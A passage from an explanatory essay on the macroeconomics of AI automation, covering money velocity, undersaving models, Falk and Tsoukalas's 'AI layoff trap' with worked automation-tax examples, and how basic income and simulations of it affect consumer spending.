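where V₀ is a constant. If c is 0.9 and the labour share falls from 60% to 50%, the part in brackets drops from 0.58 to 0.50, and velocity falls by 14%.

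The bracket is the share of output that households consume. Chen's proof assumes that velocity moves in proportion to this share, but velocity depends on all spending in GDP, including investment. If firms borrow what owners save and use it to buy machines, consumption falls as a share of output and velocity need not change. The proof therefore assumes that investment will not fill the gap, which is the point in dispute. The formula also requires owners to spend exactly the fraction that workers save, and there is no reason they should.

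Chen's main evidence is that the velocity of M2, a measure of money that consists mostly of cash and bank deposits, fell from 2.19 in 1997 to 1.41 in 2025. But American consumption rose from about 65% of GDP to about 68% over the same period, whereas Chen's explanation requires it to fall. The decline in velocity means that people and firms held about 71 cents of money for each dollar of annual GDP, up from 46. Low interest rates meant that they gave up little interest by holding deposits, and the Federal Reserve created many new deposits when it bought bonds after 2008 and in 2020.

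The theory fits the past few years even less well. Velocity has recovered from about 1.1 in mid-2020, while the labour share has fallen 1.6 points below its pre-pandemic level, according to a June 2026 post on Liberty Street Economics.

Chen presents the paper as a stress test, not a forecast, and acknowledges that cheaper goods could raise real incomes and offset the loss. He expects this to help less if firms keep the savings as profit, if households spend mainly on things AI does little to make cheaper, such as housing and health care, or if they owe fixed mortgage payments.

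The risk of mortgage default depends on how large borrowers' incomes are relative to their debt payments. In Chen's example, a borrower's income is 1.5 times the debt payments, and a permanent 20% pay cut raises the yearly chance of default from about 2% to 18%. American lenders commonly want payments below about 43% of income, which means income of at least 2.3 times the payments. For a borrower at that limit, the same formula puts the chance of default after the pay cut at only about 0.1%. Credit could still make a slump worse, but probably through people who lose their jobs altogether.

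### Too little saving

If wages shrink, an economy could also end up saving too little. In Benzell and colleagues' *Robots Are Us*, workers do all the saving and leave nothing to their children, so lower wages can reduce the money available for investment. Fornaro and Wolf's workers save nothing, so moving income away from them does not have this effect.

An invention that makes software last longer first causes a boom, because it makes programmers more valuable. Their pay rises, more people become programmers, and the young save more, which pays for more equipment. Pay and saving fall later, when old code has piled up and programmers compete with code written by people who have retired or died. Meanwhile, retired people spend the wealth they built up during the boom. Most of the capital is gone by the end, but income is only a little below its starting level because better software makes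 up for much of the missing equipment.

Kotlikoff describes this as a case of demand limiting supply, but he means that the young cannot afford to buy enough capital. Firms in the model sell everything they make. Interest rates can help distinguish this problem from weak consumer demand, because the natural rate falls when owners save too much, while rates rise when workers can save too little and capital becomes scarce. A basic income that raised consumption would help if owners were saving too much, but it could make a capital shortage worse unless the young saved part of it.

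In the model in *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015), better robots are more likely to harm future generations when people save little, and small improvements can do harm where large ones would help. Long-run output can also fall in *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026), where firms automate junior jobs that train people for senior ones. Pay then comes later in a career, so fewer people choose careers that need long experience, and the economy runs short of experienced workers. Output falls in the long run if the machines saved only a little money. The losses that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found among young workers in exposed occupations make this worth watching, although they aren't yet evidence of a shortage of senior staff.

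The weak point of *Robots Are Us* is its assumption that investment depends on young workers' savings. Kotlikoff defends the assumption that generations are selfish, and sees little evidence that parents in rich countries generally save for their heirs. But the very rich do leave large fortunes, and companies save too. Technology firms paid for most of the early AI boom out of their own profits.

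Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when that kind of saving is enough. They call the point at which income from machines and AI can pay for further automation, with no contribution from workers' savings, "breakaway". They write the condition as a surplus:

B = saving out of machine and AI income − the investment needed to continue

Investment must cover wear on existing equipment and AI systems, plus the cost of automating more tasks. Suppose output is 100, machines and AI earn 40, and their owners save half of that income. The owners can then fund 20 of investment, so if 25 is needed, workers' savings must supply the other 5. If further automation raises the owners' income to 54 and the investment needed to 26, the owners save 27 and can fund all of it themselves.

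Automation can reach this point even while it lowers output. If output in the example had fallen from 100 to 98, the owners' income could still have risen to 54, because they would have received a larger share of it. Edhan and Hellman separate the two effects and show that a large enough shift of income to owners can outweigh a fall in output. Automating the last tasks is the hardest to finance. In the simplest version of their model, automating an additional 1% of tasks costs five times as much when people do a tenth of all tasks as when they do half.

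Edhan and Hellman's result makes a shortage of savings less worrying in an economy where rich owners hold most of the machines. However, it assumes that all savings fund investment and that firms can sell what they produce. Breakaway means that owners could afford to keep automating, but it leaves open whether they would find enough customers to make that worthwhile.

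## Why firms may automate more than is good for them

Even if owners could see that automation was losing them customers, each might still have good reason to continue, as Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026). A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps everything it saves on wages, but the workers then spend less, which reduces sales at every firm they used to buy from. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and the sales that other firms lose in this way are the demand externality. Falk and Tsoukalas work out how far firms would automate because of it, and which policies would change their decisions.

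### One sector with seven firms

The model has a single sector of identical firms, each with the same number of tasks. All of them decide at the same moment what share of those tasks to give to AI. If a worker costs w per task and AI costs c, a firm saves this much on each task it automates:

s = w − c

The displaced worker recovers part of the lost pay, perhaps from a worse job or from benefits, and would have spent only some of the rest in this sector. The sector therefore loses this much in sales:

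ℓ = (share of income spent in the sector) × (1 − share of lost pay replaced) × w

In one of the paper's examples, a worker costs $1 per task and AI costs 30 cents, so a firm that automates the task saves 70 cents. The worker recovers 30 cents of the lost wage and is left 70 cents worse off. Workers spend half their income in the sector, so the sector loses 35 cents of sales (ℓ). Seven firms (N = 7) share that loss equally, and the firm that cut the job bears only ℓ/N, or 5 cents.

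Automation also becomes harder as it goes further. The model includes a cost of fitting AI into the business, equal to k times the share of tasks already automated. With k = 1, a firm that has automated half its tasks pays 50 cents to integrate the next one. The firm continues until the saving only just covers that cost and its own lost sales. The share it automates is

(s − ℓ/N) / k = (0.70 − 0.05) / 1 = 65%

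If the seven firms made the decision together, they would count all 35 cents of lost sales and choose

(s − ℓ) / k = (0.70 − 0.35) / 1 = 35%

The results per task, averaged over all the sector's tasks, are:

| Share of tasks automated | Gain in profit | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 cents |
| 35% (joint optimum) | 6.1 cents | 75.5 cents |
| 65% (what firms choose) | 1.6 cents | 54.5 cents |

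In this example, both workers and owners do worse at 65% automation than at 35%. Workers' income is 28% lower, and owners miss out on nearly three-quarters of the extra profit they could have gained. Owners still earn slightly more than they would with no automation.

The gap depends on how many firms share the lost sales. A monopolist bears the whole loss and automates 35%. Two firms would each automate 52.5%, and even with thousands of firms the share would not exceed 70%. With these numbers, a sector of seven firms already has a gap of 30 points out of a possible 35, so a large gap is not limited to the fragmented industries where Falk and Tsoukalas expect the worst problem.

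### Why firms would not hold back

Under harsher assumptions, automation leaves every firm worse off than if none had automated. Suppose that AI costs 60 cents per task, integration costs nothing, and displaced workers would have spent all their pay in the sector but recover none of it. Each automated task then saves 40 cents and reduces the sector's sales by $1. With seven firms, the one that automates loses only about 14 cents of those sales, so it profits from automating everything, whatever its rivals do. If all seven do so, each is 60 cents per task worse off. A firm that held back alone would be 86 cents worse off, because it would still lose sales to its rivals' job cuts and would save nothing.

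Firms deciding whether to automate face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves everyone worse off. Understanding the problem does not solve it. "Every firm feels a tiny pinch", Tsoukalas says in Boston University's *New BU Research Reveals an “AI Layoff Trap”* (2026), but no firm feels the full effect of its own layoffs.

Firms could try to agree to automate less. In the seven-firm example, suppose four firms chose their level of automation together, taking into account how much each one's automation reduces the others' sales. They would automate 50% of their work, and each would gain 2.8 cents per task instead of 1.6. The three outsiders would stay at 65% and gain 4.6 cents. A member that secretly returned to 65% would gain 3.9 cents, so each member has a reason to cheat. The other members would struggle to catch it, since they cannot easily see how much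 of its work AI does. Automation is also costly to reverse, which makes it hard to punish cheating later.

Sharing profits with workers would reduce automation only a little. If the seven firms gave workers all their profits, and workers spent half of that money in the sector, the automated share would fall from 65% to 61%. No firm would share its profits voluntarily, because only about 7 cents of each dollar it shared would come back to it as sales.

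### Basic income and replacement pay

Falk and Tsoukalas treat a basic income as a flat payment from general government revenue, which people receive whether or not they have lost a job. This adds a fixed amount to the sector's sales, say 20 cents per task to each firm's revenue. Every firm is richer, but automating the last task still saves 70 cents and costs 65 cents in integration and 5 cents in lost sales, so the firm still automates 65% of its tasks. A tax on profits also leaves the decision unchanged, because it takes the same fraction of the profit whatever the firm chooses.

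Payments that go only to displaced workers do enter the calculation. Wage insurance, for example, covers part of the difference between a worker's old pay and new pay. If it raised the share of lost pay that workers recover from 30% to 60%, each automated task would cost the sector 20 cents of sales instead of 35. The joint optimum would rise from 35% to 50%, and firms would automate 67% instead of 65%. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 17, even though firms would automate slightly more, because each layoff would reduce sales by less. If workers recovered all their lost pay, firms would choose the joint optimum of 70% without any other policy.

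In their abstract, Falk and Tsoukalas list universal basic income (UBI) among the policies that cannot eliminate the problem. They are more careful in the body of the paper, where they warn that the result "should not be read as a verdict on all UBI designs". They also say that the payment would raise living standards and could complement a tax on automation.

Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, argues in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that this caveat should have been the headline. He says the paper defines the payment as something that cannot affect behaviour and then finds that it doesn't. He argues that displaced workers with a guaranteed income floor can afford to retrain, start a business or wait for a good job instead of taking the first bad one. They would then recover more of their lost pay, which narrows the gap in the model.

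Santens is right that the model assumes an income floor cannot change the share of pay that displaced workers recover, but the effect could go either way. Someone who can afford to wait may find a better job, or may spend longer without one and earn less in the meantime. The effect might also be modest. If a floor raised the recovered share from 30% to 40%, the gap would shrink from 30 points to about 26. Firms would not automate more slowly, which Santens would welcome because he wants machines to take over work as fast as they safely can. He blames the harm on a system in which people need a job to have an income.

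He adds that people with a secure income may pay extra for live music or handmade goods, which would support human work. The model cannot show this because it treats AI output and human output as identical.

A basic income could have the unwanted side effect of increasing automation if new firms can enter the sector. Higher sales attract more firms, and each then bears a smaller share of the demand its automation destroys. The effect is small in the example, where doubling the number of firms from 7 to 14 raises the automated share from 65% to 67.5%.

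### A tax on each automated task

The remedy that closes the gap in the model is a charge on each automated task, equal to the sales that the firm's decision costs its rivals:

τ = ℓ × (1 − 1/N) = 0.35 × 6/7 = 30 cents

The tax cuts the firm's saving from 70 cents to 40. Subtracting the firm's own 5 cents of lost sales leaves 35 cents, so it automates 35% of its tasks, which is the joint optimum. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the harm they cause to others.

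The tax does not have to be exact to help. In the model, the loss grows with the square of the gap between the tax and its right size, so a tax of 15 cents, half the right size, removes three-quarters of the loss. A tax of 60 cents, twice the right size, would lead firms to automate only 5% of their tasks, and owners would lose as much as with no tax.

Owners benefit from the tax only if they get enough of the revenue back. The tax raises 10.5 cents per task on average, more than the 6.1 cents that firms gain from automating 35% of their work, so a firm that received no rebate would be worse off than without the tax. If the government instead paid the revenue to the sector's workers as a flat dividend, and they spent half of it in the sector, workers' income would be 86 cents per task instead of 54.5, and owners would gain 0.9 cents instead of 1.6. Santens favours a similar combination, in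 which an automation tax pays for a basic income, though he would use other taxes as well.

Falk and Tsoukalas would rather spend the tax revenue on displaced workers, through temporary pay supplements and retraining. If that raised the share of lost pay that workers recover to 60%, the right tax would fall from 30 cents to about 17 cents.

Proposals to tax machines predate this model. Mahroum (2018) recounts in *The AI Debate We Need* that Mady Delvaux of the European Parliament suggested a robot tax and the Microsoft founder Bill Gates later endorsed it. The economist Robert Shiller thought the idea was worth considering because replacing people with robots imposes costs on others.

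Greg Casar, a US congressman, gives another reason in The American Prospect. He points out that the government taxes wages but not AI, so a firm that automates a job also saves payroll tax. American employers pay 7.65% on most wages. Adding that to the example raises the saving per task from 70 cents to nearly 78 cents and the automated share to about 73%. An equal tax on AI would remove this extra incentive but not the gap caused by lost sales.

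Casar would charge AI providers, with a higher rate for big corporations' use. A provider's bill does not show whether its customer replaced a worker or helped one work faster, so a tax on all AI use would also discourage uses that replace nobody. The tax in the model applies only to tasks that AI takes over from people. To collect it, a government would have to compare payrolls with firms' purchases of AI, and firms would have an incentive to describe replacement as assistance. A country that acted alone might also push automation abroad. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or border charges like those some governments use for carbon.

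### Relaxing the assumptions

The basic model assumes fixed wages, but layoffs usually push wages down, which makes AI less attractive. If the wage in the example fell from $1 to 80 cents, automating a task would save 50 cents and lose 28 cents of sales. Firms would automate 46% of tasks and the joint optimum would be 22%, so the gap would shrink from 30 points to 24. It would disappear only if the wage fell to about 32 cents, when the 2 cents a firm saved on a task would no longer exceed its own share of the lost sales. Workers would keep their jobs at that wage, but they would earn only about 2 cents more per task than AI costs.

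Owners in the basic model spend none of their profits in the sector. If they spent half their profits there, each firm would bear more of the loss in demand it caused, but the automated share would fall only from 65% to 61%. In a version without integration costs, owners can make up all the lost sales if they spend at least ℓ/s (half, in this example) of their profits in the sector. The earlier rough estimate of spending by well-off American shareholders was far lower, about 16 cents a year for each dollar a firm saves on wages.

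Better AI widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for their owners as a group. If AI produced 20% more per task than a worker, a firm that automated would take customers from its rivals. With the outside spending that the paper assumes, and one unit of work per firm, firms would automate about 89% of their tasks. All firms would expand equally, so none would gain market share. The best level for owners as a group would stay at 35%, because they gain nothing from extra output when its price falls in proportion.

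A weakness of this result is that the paper's measure of loss includes only wages and profits, and so leaves out what customers gain from lower prices. In the basic version of the model, AI and workers produce the same amount per task, so the sector makes and sells just as much however far it automates, and weaker spending only lowers the price. With the same assumptions about outside spending and work per firm, the price is about 6% lower at 65% automation than at 35%. The joint optimum is therefore partly what a cartel would choose, limiting automation to keep prices up. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates the gains from more productive AI. Workers in the sector still lose, since their income falls by much more than prices.

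They describe the single sector as a cautious choice, because in a real economy layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in others. That is true of displaced workers' spending, but a model with several sectors would also include spending by people who gain from automation. The 30 cents a firm pays for AI becomes income for AI suppliers, and the money it spends on integration becomes income for engineers. In the one-sector model, none of this money comes back as sales. Including several sectors could therefore make the problem larger or smaller.

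The model also leaves out saving and interest rates, so owners' unspent profits do not finance investment and no central bank can cut rates. If cheaper credit led others to spend as much as displaced workers stopped spending, firms as a group would lose no sales, and the tax would have no lost demand to correct. The demand externality therefore matters most when investment and interest rate cuts cannot prevent a slump. At other times, sales lost by one industry largely go to others.

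The model also covers only one period. Over time displaced workers may find better jobs, and the right tax would shrink. A study of robot taxes by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles finds that the best tax falls to zero as displaced workers retire and new workers choose their occupations knowing about the robots. If displaced workers moved into better-paid work quickly enough, firms would automate too little. At 120% of their old pay, displaced workers would add 10 cents to the sector's sales for each automated task. Firms would then automate about 71% of tasks when the joint optimum was 80%, and the remedy would be a subsidy.

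Falk and Tsoukalas think that pay losses are more likely. Past layoffs have left workers with large and lasting losses, and AI may learn newly created jobs faster than people can move into them, as Boston University explains. The size of the tax depends on this judgement about the future.

The authors say they have identified a structural vulnerability, not a crisis already under way. They expect the trap to show up as falling profits during mass layoffs, a distinctive combination because cost-cutting technology normally raises profits. They suggest looking for it first in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. Neither falling profits nor mass layoffs were visible in the American economy as a whole in late 2026, when unemployment was 4% and profits were far above their 2019 level.

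Even the early evidence of displacement is open to dispute. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a 2026 study by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI. But the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and they think rising interest rates explain the timing better than AI does.

### Workers who cannot borrow

Firms might also automate too fast even when they have enough customers. In *Inefficient Automation* (2025), Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi begin with two problems that displaced workers face. They take time to move into new work, and they can borrow little while they do it. A clerk who will earn a good wage again in three years would like to borrow against it now, but no bank will lend enough, so the clerk has to cut spending sharply until then.

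Displaced workers lose income at once, while much of the extra output from automation comes later, as they become productive elsewhere. Suppose that automating a clerk's job costs the clerk $100 this year and produces $110 in benefits next year. At an interest rate of 5%, next year's $110 is worth about $105 today, so the firm automates the job. But a clerk who is short of money might not give up $100 now for less than $150 next year. Because the firm uses the market interest rate, which does not reflect how badly displaced workers need money now, it automates too quickly.

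Beraja and Zorzi find that a government that cannot fully make up for the lack of credit should slow automation while workers move, even if it does not want to redistribute income. They find gains from slowing it even when social insurance is generous.

Both models support a tax on automation, but they differ on the effects of cash payments. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a flat payment raises every firm's sales but doesn't change how much it automates. In Beraja and Zorzi's, money that reaches displaced workers while they move to new work eases the problem itself, because it partly replaces the loan they cannot get. A basic income would provide some of that help without anyone having to identify who had lost a job to a machine. But it would pay the same amount to people who had lost nothing, so for a given budget each displaced worker would receive much less than from a temporary payment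 to those workers alone.

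## How a basic income adds to consumer spending

*The AI Layoff Trap* treats a basic income as a fixed addition to every firm's sales, but its model leaves out who pays for it. When that is included, sales can rise by much less than the total paid out, and the size of the rise depends on how much each household gains or loses overall.

### Net transfers

A household's net transfer is what it receives from a payment scheme minus the tax it pays to fund the scheme. In a hypothetical town, five adults each get $6,000 a year, and a 10% tax on everyone's income raises the $30,000 this costs.

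| Income | Payment | Tax | Net transfer | Marginal propensity to consume | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $6,000 | $0 | +$6,000 | 0.9 | +$5,400 |
| $20,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 | +$4,000 | 0.8 | +$3,200 |
| $40,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 | +$2,000 | 0.7 | +$1,400 |
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $0 | 0.6 | $0 |
| $180,000 | $6,000 | $18,000 | −$12,000 | 0.4 | −$4,800 |
| All five | $30,000 | $30,000 | $0 | | +$5,200 |

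The last column follows a general rule:

change in consumption = sum over all households of (net transfer × marginal propensity to consume)

The town pays out $30,000 but moves only $12,000 from one person to others, and spending rises by $5,200. If all five people spent the same share of an extra dollar, spending would not rise. Any multiplier effect would add to the $5,200, provided local firms can produce more.

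If the town borrowed the $30,000 instead, nobody would pay for it yet, so all five net transfers would be +$6,000. Spending would rise by $20,400, almost four times as much. That figure is probably too high, because people who expected the town to tax them later might save some of the money. A cut in existing benefits works like a tax. If the adult with no income already received $6,000 in benefits and the new payment replaced them, she would have nothing extra to spend.

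### Equivalence with a negative income tax

A negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman popularised in 1962, pays people whose income falls below a threshold and taxes people above it. In the town, the formula could be

net payment = $6,000 − 10% of income

Someone earning $20,000 would get $4,000, someone earning $60,000 would get nothing, and the richest adult would pay $12,000. These net transfers are the same as before, and so is the reward for working, since each adult still keeps 90 cents of an extra dollar earned. But the town's budget now shows $12,000 of payments instead of $30,000, so a basic income looks more expensive than a negative income tax that does the same thing.

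A basic income and a negative income tax can differ in when the money arrives. Suppose a clerk earning $5,000 a month loses her job at the end of March. Under the basic income, her tax cancels out the payment while she is working, and from April she gets $500 a month, or $4,500 by December. A negative income tax that the government works out from her annual tax return gives her the same $4,500, but not until the following spring. If she has no savings and can't borrow, she has to cut her spending in the meantime.

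Sahm, Nuñez and Balakrishnan (2021), in *Model Behavior*, report that unpredictable income causes hardship for a fifth of American families with incomes under $25,000 a year. A monthly payment would help them cover rent or child care when their hours drop. A negative income tax could also pay monthly, as Britain's Universal Credit does, but the government would need up-to-date information on everyone's pay.

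Take-up also differs, because people often have to claim a payment that depends on income. The US tax authority estimates that about one in five eligible workers doesn't claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a wage supplement for low earners. Suppose the town's adult with no income never files a tax return. The richest adult still pays $12,000, but the government keeps $6,000 of it, and total spending falls by $200 instead of rising by $5,200. A universal payment can also miss people. When the United States expanded its Child Tax Credit in 2021, it had to find parents who did not normally file tax returns.

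### Replacing lost wages in Imas's model

The same rule gives a rough idea of how large a payment would offset a fall in the labour share. The illustrative calculation below uses Imas's assumptions, but he does not make it himself, and it is not a forecast.

In his model, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20. Suppose that workers are nine tenths of the population, everyone gets the same payment, and owners pay for all of it. If the payments total P, workers receive 0.9P. Owners pay P and get 0.1P back, so they lose 0.9P. Consumption changes by

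0.9P × 0.90 − 0.9P × 0.20 = 0.63P

Output starts at 100, the labour share at 60% and baseline consumption at 38. If the labour share falls to 57%, households want to buy only 97.9 when output is 100, which leaves a gap of 2.1. Closing the gap takes payments of 2.1 / 0.63 = 3.3, or 3.3% of GDP. For the United States in 2025, that would have been about $250 a month per person.

Workers gain 3 points of GDP after tax, exactly what they had lost. This restores the old division of income, and so the old level of spending, whatever the two propensities to consume are.

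If the labour share falls to 5%, Imas assumes that cheaper goods raise baseline consumption to 40, with output set at 100. Households then want to buy 63.5, which leaves a gap of 36.5. Closing it takes payments of 36.5 / 0.63, or about 58% of GDP, which is about $4,400 a month per person. Owners would pay 61% of their income in tax and get a tenth of that tax back.

The cost of a basic income depends heavily on who pays for it. If the government taxed all income at the same rate, workers would fund much of their own basic income.

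| Labour share falls to | Who pays | Total payments, % of GDP | Net gain to workers, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | Owners only | 3.3 | 3 |
| 57% | Everyone, in proportion to income | 9.1 | 3 |
| 5% | Owners only | 58 | 52 |
| 5% | Everyone, in proportion to income | 61 | 52 |

Like Imas's equation, the illustration leaves out investment and interest rates. A central bank with room to cut rates might close the smaller gap without any payments. The illustration also assumes that owners facing a 61% tax neither invest less nor move their money abroad. The payments only bring output back to 100, although AI would have raised what the economy can produce. If potential output had reached 150, selling all of it would take payments of about 79% of that larger GDP.

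Treating workers as one group also hides how unevenly they may lose income. A three-point fall in the labour share might mean that one worker in twenty loses all their pay. The payment would restore workers' total income, but a family that had lost its only wage would get the same $250 a month per person as everyone else.

### What a flat payment does in a recession

Suppose 100 workers each earn $4,000 a month when employed, and a recession raises the number out of work from 4 to 10. Total pay falls by $24,000 a month. Unemployment insurance that replaced half of each lost wage would pay out $20,000 a month instead of $8,000, and the increase would make up half of the fall. A basic income of $500 a month per person would cost $50,000 a month both before and during the recession. It would leave the six newly jobless people with something to live on, but it would not replace any of the spending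 lost with their wages.

Economists call a programme an automatic stabiliser if it puts more money into the economy in a downturn without a new law. The payment itself doesn't do this, but an income tax that funds it does, because people who lose their pay stop owing tax on it. In the earlier multiplier example, a 25% income tax gave a multiplier of about 1.7. Raising the tax to 35% would reduce the multiplier to about 1.5, so the same initial fall in sales would lead to a smaller total fall. This only works if the government lets its deficit grow during the recession. If it cut the payment to match falling tax revenue, it would make the recession worse.

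A steady basic income has advantages over unemployment insurance, which in most American states lasts up to 26 weeks and generally excludes the self-employed and people who have never had a job. In the years before the pandemic, fewer than a third of unemployed Americans received it. Monroe (2026), in *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*, treats the unemployed who lack this insurance as a concern in AI-related disruptions as well as in ordinary downturns. The clearest early sign of harm from AI is that firms are hiring fewer beginners. A graduate who never gets a first job usually can't claim unemployment insurance but would receive a basic income.

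Sahm and her co-authors note that families with a guaranteed income may also see less need for emergency savings, although millions have hardly any savings to reduce. Families that saved less would spend more in good years but might have less to fall back on in a recession.

The effect on output also depends on when the money is spent. Sahm and colleagues cite work by the economists Alan Auerbach and Yuriy Gorodnichenko, who found that extra government spending raises GDP by more than its cost in recessions, while in expansions a fall in private investment offsets part of the gain. A government that always pays the same basic income therefore spends a lot of money when it does least for output. Claudia Sahm has separately proposed stimulus payments that start automatically once the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. A government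 could add such a top-up to a small basic income.

### Fixed and indexed payments

A payment fixed in dollars shrinks relative to average income as output per person grows. If output per person grows by 2% a year, the ratio of the payment to average income halves in 35 years. At 18% a year, the growth rate in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, it halves in just over four years. Governments can avoid this by linking the payment to output or to owners' income.

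| Payment rule | As output grows | If the labour share falls | In a recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | Shrinks relative to incomes | Does not change | Does not change |
| Fixed share of GDP | Keeps pace | Stays the same share of GDP | Falls |
| Fixed share of owners' income | Keeps pace | Rises | Falls, usually by more than GDP |
| Equal to wages lost to automation | Depends on wages | Rises | Rises if job losses count |

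In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) prefer linking a basic income to capital income and funding it from capital taxes. They expect AI that can do all essential work to push the income share of physical capital, such as computers and robots, towards 100%. Wages, and any payment linked to them, would then be a poor guide to what people could afford.

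In the illustration, taxing owners' income at a constant rate would not keep spending steady if the labour share fell. A payment of 3.3% of GDP takes about 8% of owners' income when the labour share is 57%. At a labour share of 50%, the same tax rate would raise 3.9% of GDP, but restoring spending would take 11% of GDP. The tax rate would have to rise, and payments would grow by about 1.1% of GDP for each point that the labour share lost.

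Both kinds of indexing also reduce payments in a recession, when people most need them. Profits usually fall faster than GDP, so linking payments to owners' income makes this worse. Basing the payment on a five-year average would soften the drop, but payments would also rise more slowly after a sudden wave of automation.

### The Roosevelt Institute's simulation

The best-known estimate of how a basic income would affect the whole American economy comes from *Modeling the Macroeconomic Effects of a Universal Basic Income* (Nikiforos, Steinbaum and Zezza, 2017), a report for the Roosevelt Institute, a left-leaning think tank. The report uses a model from the Levy Economics Institute to estimate GDP after eight years under three schemes, each phased in over four years from 2017.

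| Scheme | Annual cost | Change in GDP if the government borrows |
|---|---|---|
| $250 a month for each child under 16 | $208 billion | +0.79% |
| $500 a month for each adult | $1,495 billion | +6.5% |
| $1,000 a month for each adult | $2,990 billion | +12.56% |

The largest scheme cost about 16% of GDP, and each dollar of payments added roughly 80 cents of output. This multiplier is modest, so the total effect on output is large mainly because the payments are large. Growth speeds up only while the economy adjusts, then returns to its previous rate, with output permanently higher.

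In the basic version of the model, a basic income funded by taxes on households doesn't change GDP. That version treats all households as one, which spends 70 cents of each extra dollar, so paying it a dollar and taxing it a dollar has no effect. Nikiforos and his co-authors then divided households by income and assumed, based on earlier studies and survey data, that the poorest fifth spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and the top 1% spend 30. With these plausible values, the tax-funded $1,000 payment raises GDP by 2.62%, as Morris (2017) reported in *Universal Basic Income Could Grow the U.S. Economy by an Extra 12.5%*.

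The tax increases are steep, equal in total to about 120% of all the federal tax that households paid in 2013. The average tax rate rises by 35 percentage points for the top 1% and by 12 points for the second-highest-earning fifth of households (the 60th to 80th percentiles), though that fifth still gains after tax.

Borrowing does so much better because the model is demand-led, meaning that total spending determines output. Under the borrowing plan, everyone's net transfer is positive, and extra orders always bring extra production because the model has no upper limit on what the economy can make. The model also assumes that people don't work less when they receive the payment or when their taxes rise, and that the Federal Reserve doesn't raise interest rates in response. Nikiforos and colleagues say their results would be quite different if the economy were near its potential.

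They argued that the economy was producing far below its capacity, because GDP in 2016 was 14% lower than official forecasters had expected ten years earlier. But an overly optimistic forecast can also produce such a gap. Unemployment fell from 4.7% to 3.5% over the next three years without much inflation, so the economy had some slack, but this falls far short of showing that it could have produced another 12%. There was probably less slack in November 2026, when unemployment was 4% and inflation was 3.7%.

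The Niskanen Center, a think tank, published a critique by a writer who supports basic income but compared the study to claims that tax cuts pay for themselves. *Options for Universal Basic Income*, from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, analyzed the $500 plan with a different model. "We found just the opposite effect", Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton Budget Model, told Knowledge at Wharton. In its model, GDP after 15 years is almost 10% lower if the government borrows to fund the plan, and less than 2% lower if it raises payroll taxes. The model treats the economy as already near its potential, so government borrowing pushes up interest rates and reduces investment. People in the model also work less when they have more income.

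Net transfers matter in the Wharton results too. If the money came from outside the economy, with no borrowing and no tax, GDP would be about 4% lower, a larger drop than with the payroll tax. Under the tax, high earners gain little or nothing overall, so the payment gives them less reason to cut their hours. Wharton took the largest estimate of how much people cut their work from a study of Alaska's annual dividend, though that study found no effect on employment.

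Sahm and her co-authors also compared six models by scaling each to a payment costing 0.5% of GDP. Two predicted that GDP would rise by 0.3–0.4%, and four predicted that it would fall by 0.2–0.4%. In most of these models, the economy always runs at full capacity, so the weak demand that a payment would be meant to fix cannot occur.

### Newer simulations

Several recent studies don't test whether a basic income would make up for a shortage of consumer demand. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, output is always at its potential and investment absorbs whatever households don't consume, so there is never a shortage of buyers for a basic income to correct. Awal and Hashmi (2025), in *Universal Basic Income in an Entrepreneurial Economy*, find that a $10,000 annual payment reduces inequality in the long run but lowers overall welfare by 6.2%, partly because income taxes have to rise by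 43%. They model business owners' saving and investment but don't test whether firms can find customers.

*Macroeconomic implications of a basic income* (Kőműves, Thoung and Zagdanski, 2022) simulates the British economy up to 2035 using a demand-led model from the consultancy Cambridge Econometrics. The first scheme it tests pays most adults £4,174 a year and costs £321 billion, which the government covers by raising taxes and withdrawing £154 billion of existing benefits. The poorest tenth's income rises by more than 20% and the richest tenth's falls by 7%, but GDP ends up only 0.4% higher. The second scheme pays everyone about £1,200 a year and costs £81 billion, which the central bank covers with new money. It raises GDP by 2.5%, about six times as much as the larger scheme, because nobody's taxes or benefits change to pay for it.

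The researchers also simulated automation that removes 15% of British jobs by 2035. GDP rises at first while firms buy robots, then drops as wages disappear, and by 2035 it is 5.4% lower than without automation. Incomes fall by about 20% for some of the poorest households and 7% for the richest. In another simulation, the government makes an equal payment to everyone, again with new money, and raises it each year to make up for lost wages. The payment reaches £2,231 a person in 2035, and GDP is then only 0.4% lower than without automation, though employment is still 14% lower. The researchers doubled the amount of automation, raised the payment to match, and got much the same result.

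Of these simulations, this one comes closest to showing a basic income replacing lost wages as a source of spending. The result depends on a model in which nothing pulls the economy back to full capacity, and on a payment that grows with the losses. A flat payment would have fallen further behind the losses each year. Kőműves and colleagues set the payment to restore household income to what it would have been without robots, but the robots greatly increase what the economy can produce, so much of the extra output they make possible would still have no buyers.

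## Setting a basic income by what the economy can produce

Kőműves and colleagues raised their simulated payment each year to match the wages lost to robots. The Greshm Institute, a basic income think tank, would instead raise a payment as far as the economy's capacity allows, starting now, whether or not machines are replacing workers. On his website, the institute's cofounder, Derek Van Gorder, calls a basic income a "macroeconomic policy lever", meaning a tool for steering total spending, like interest rates.

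### Jobs as a way of handing out money

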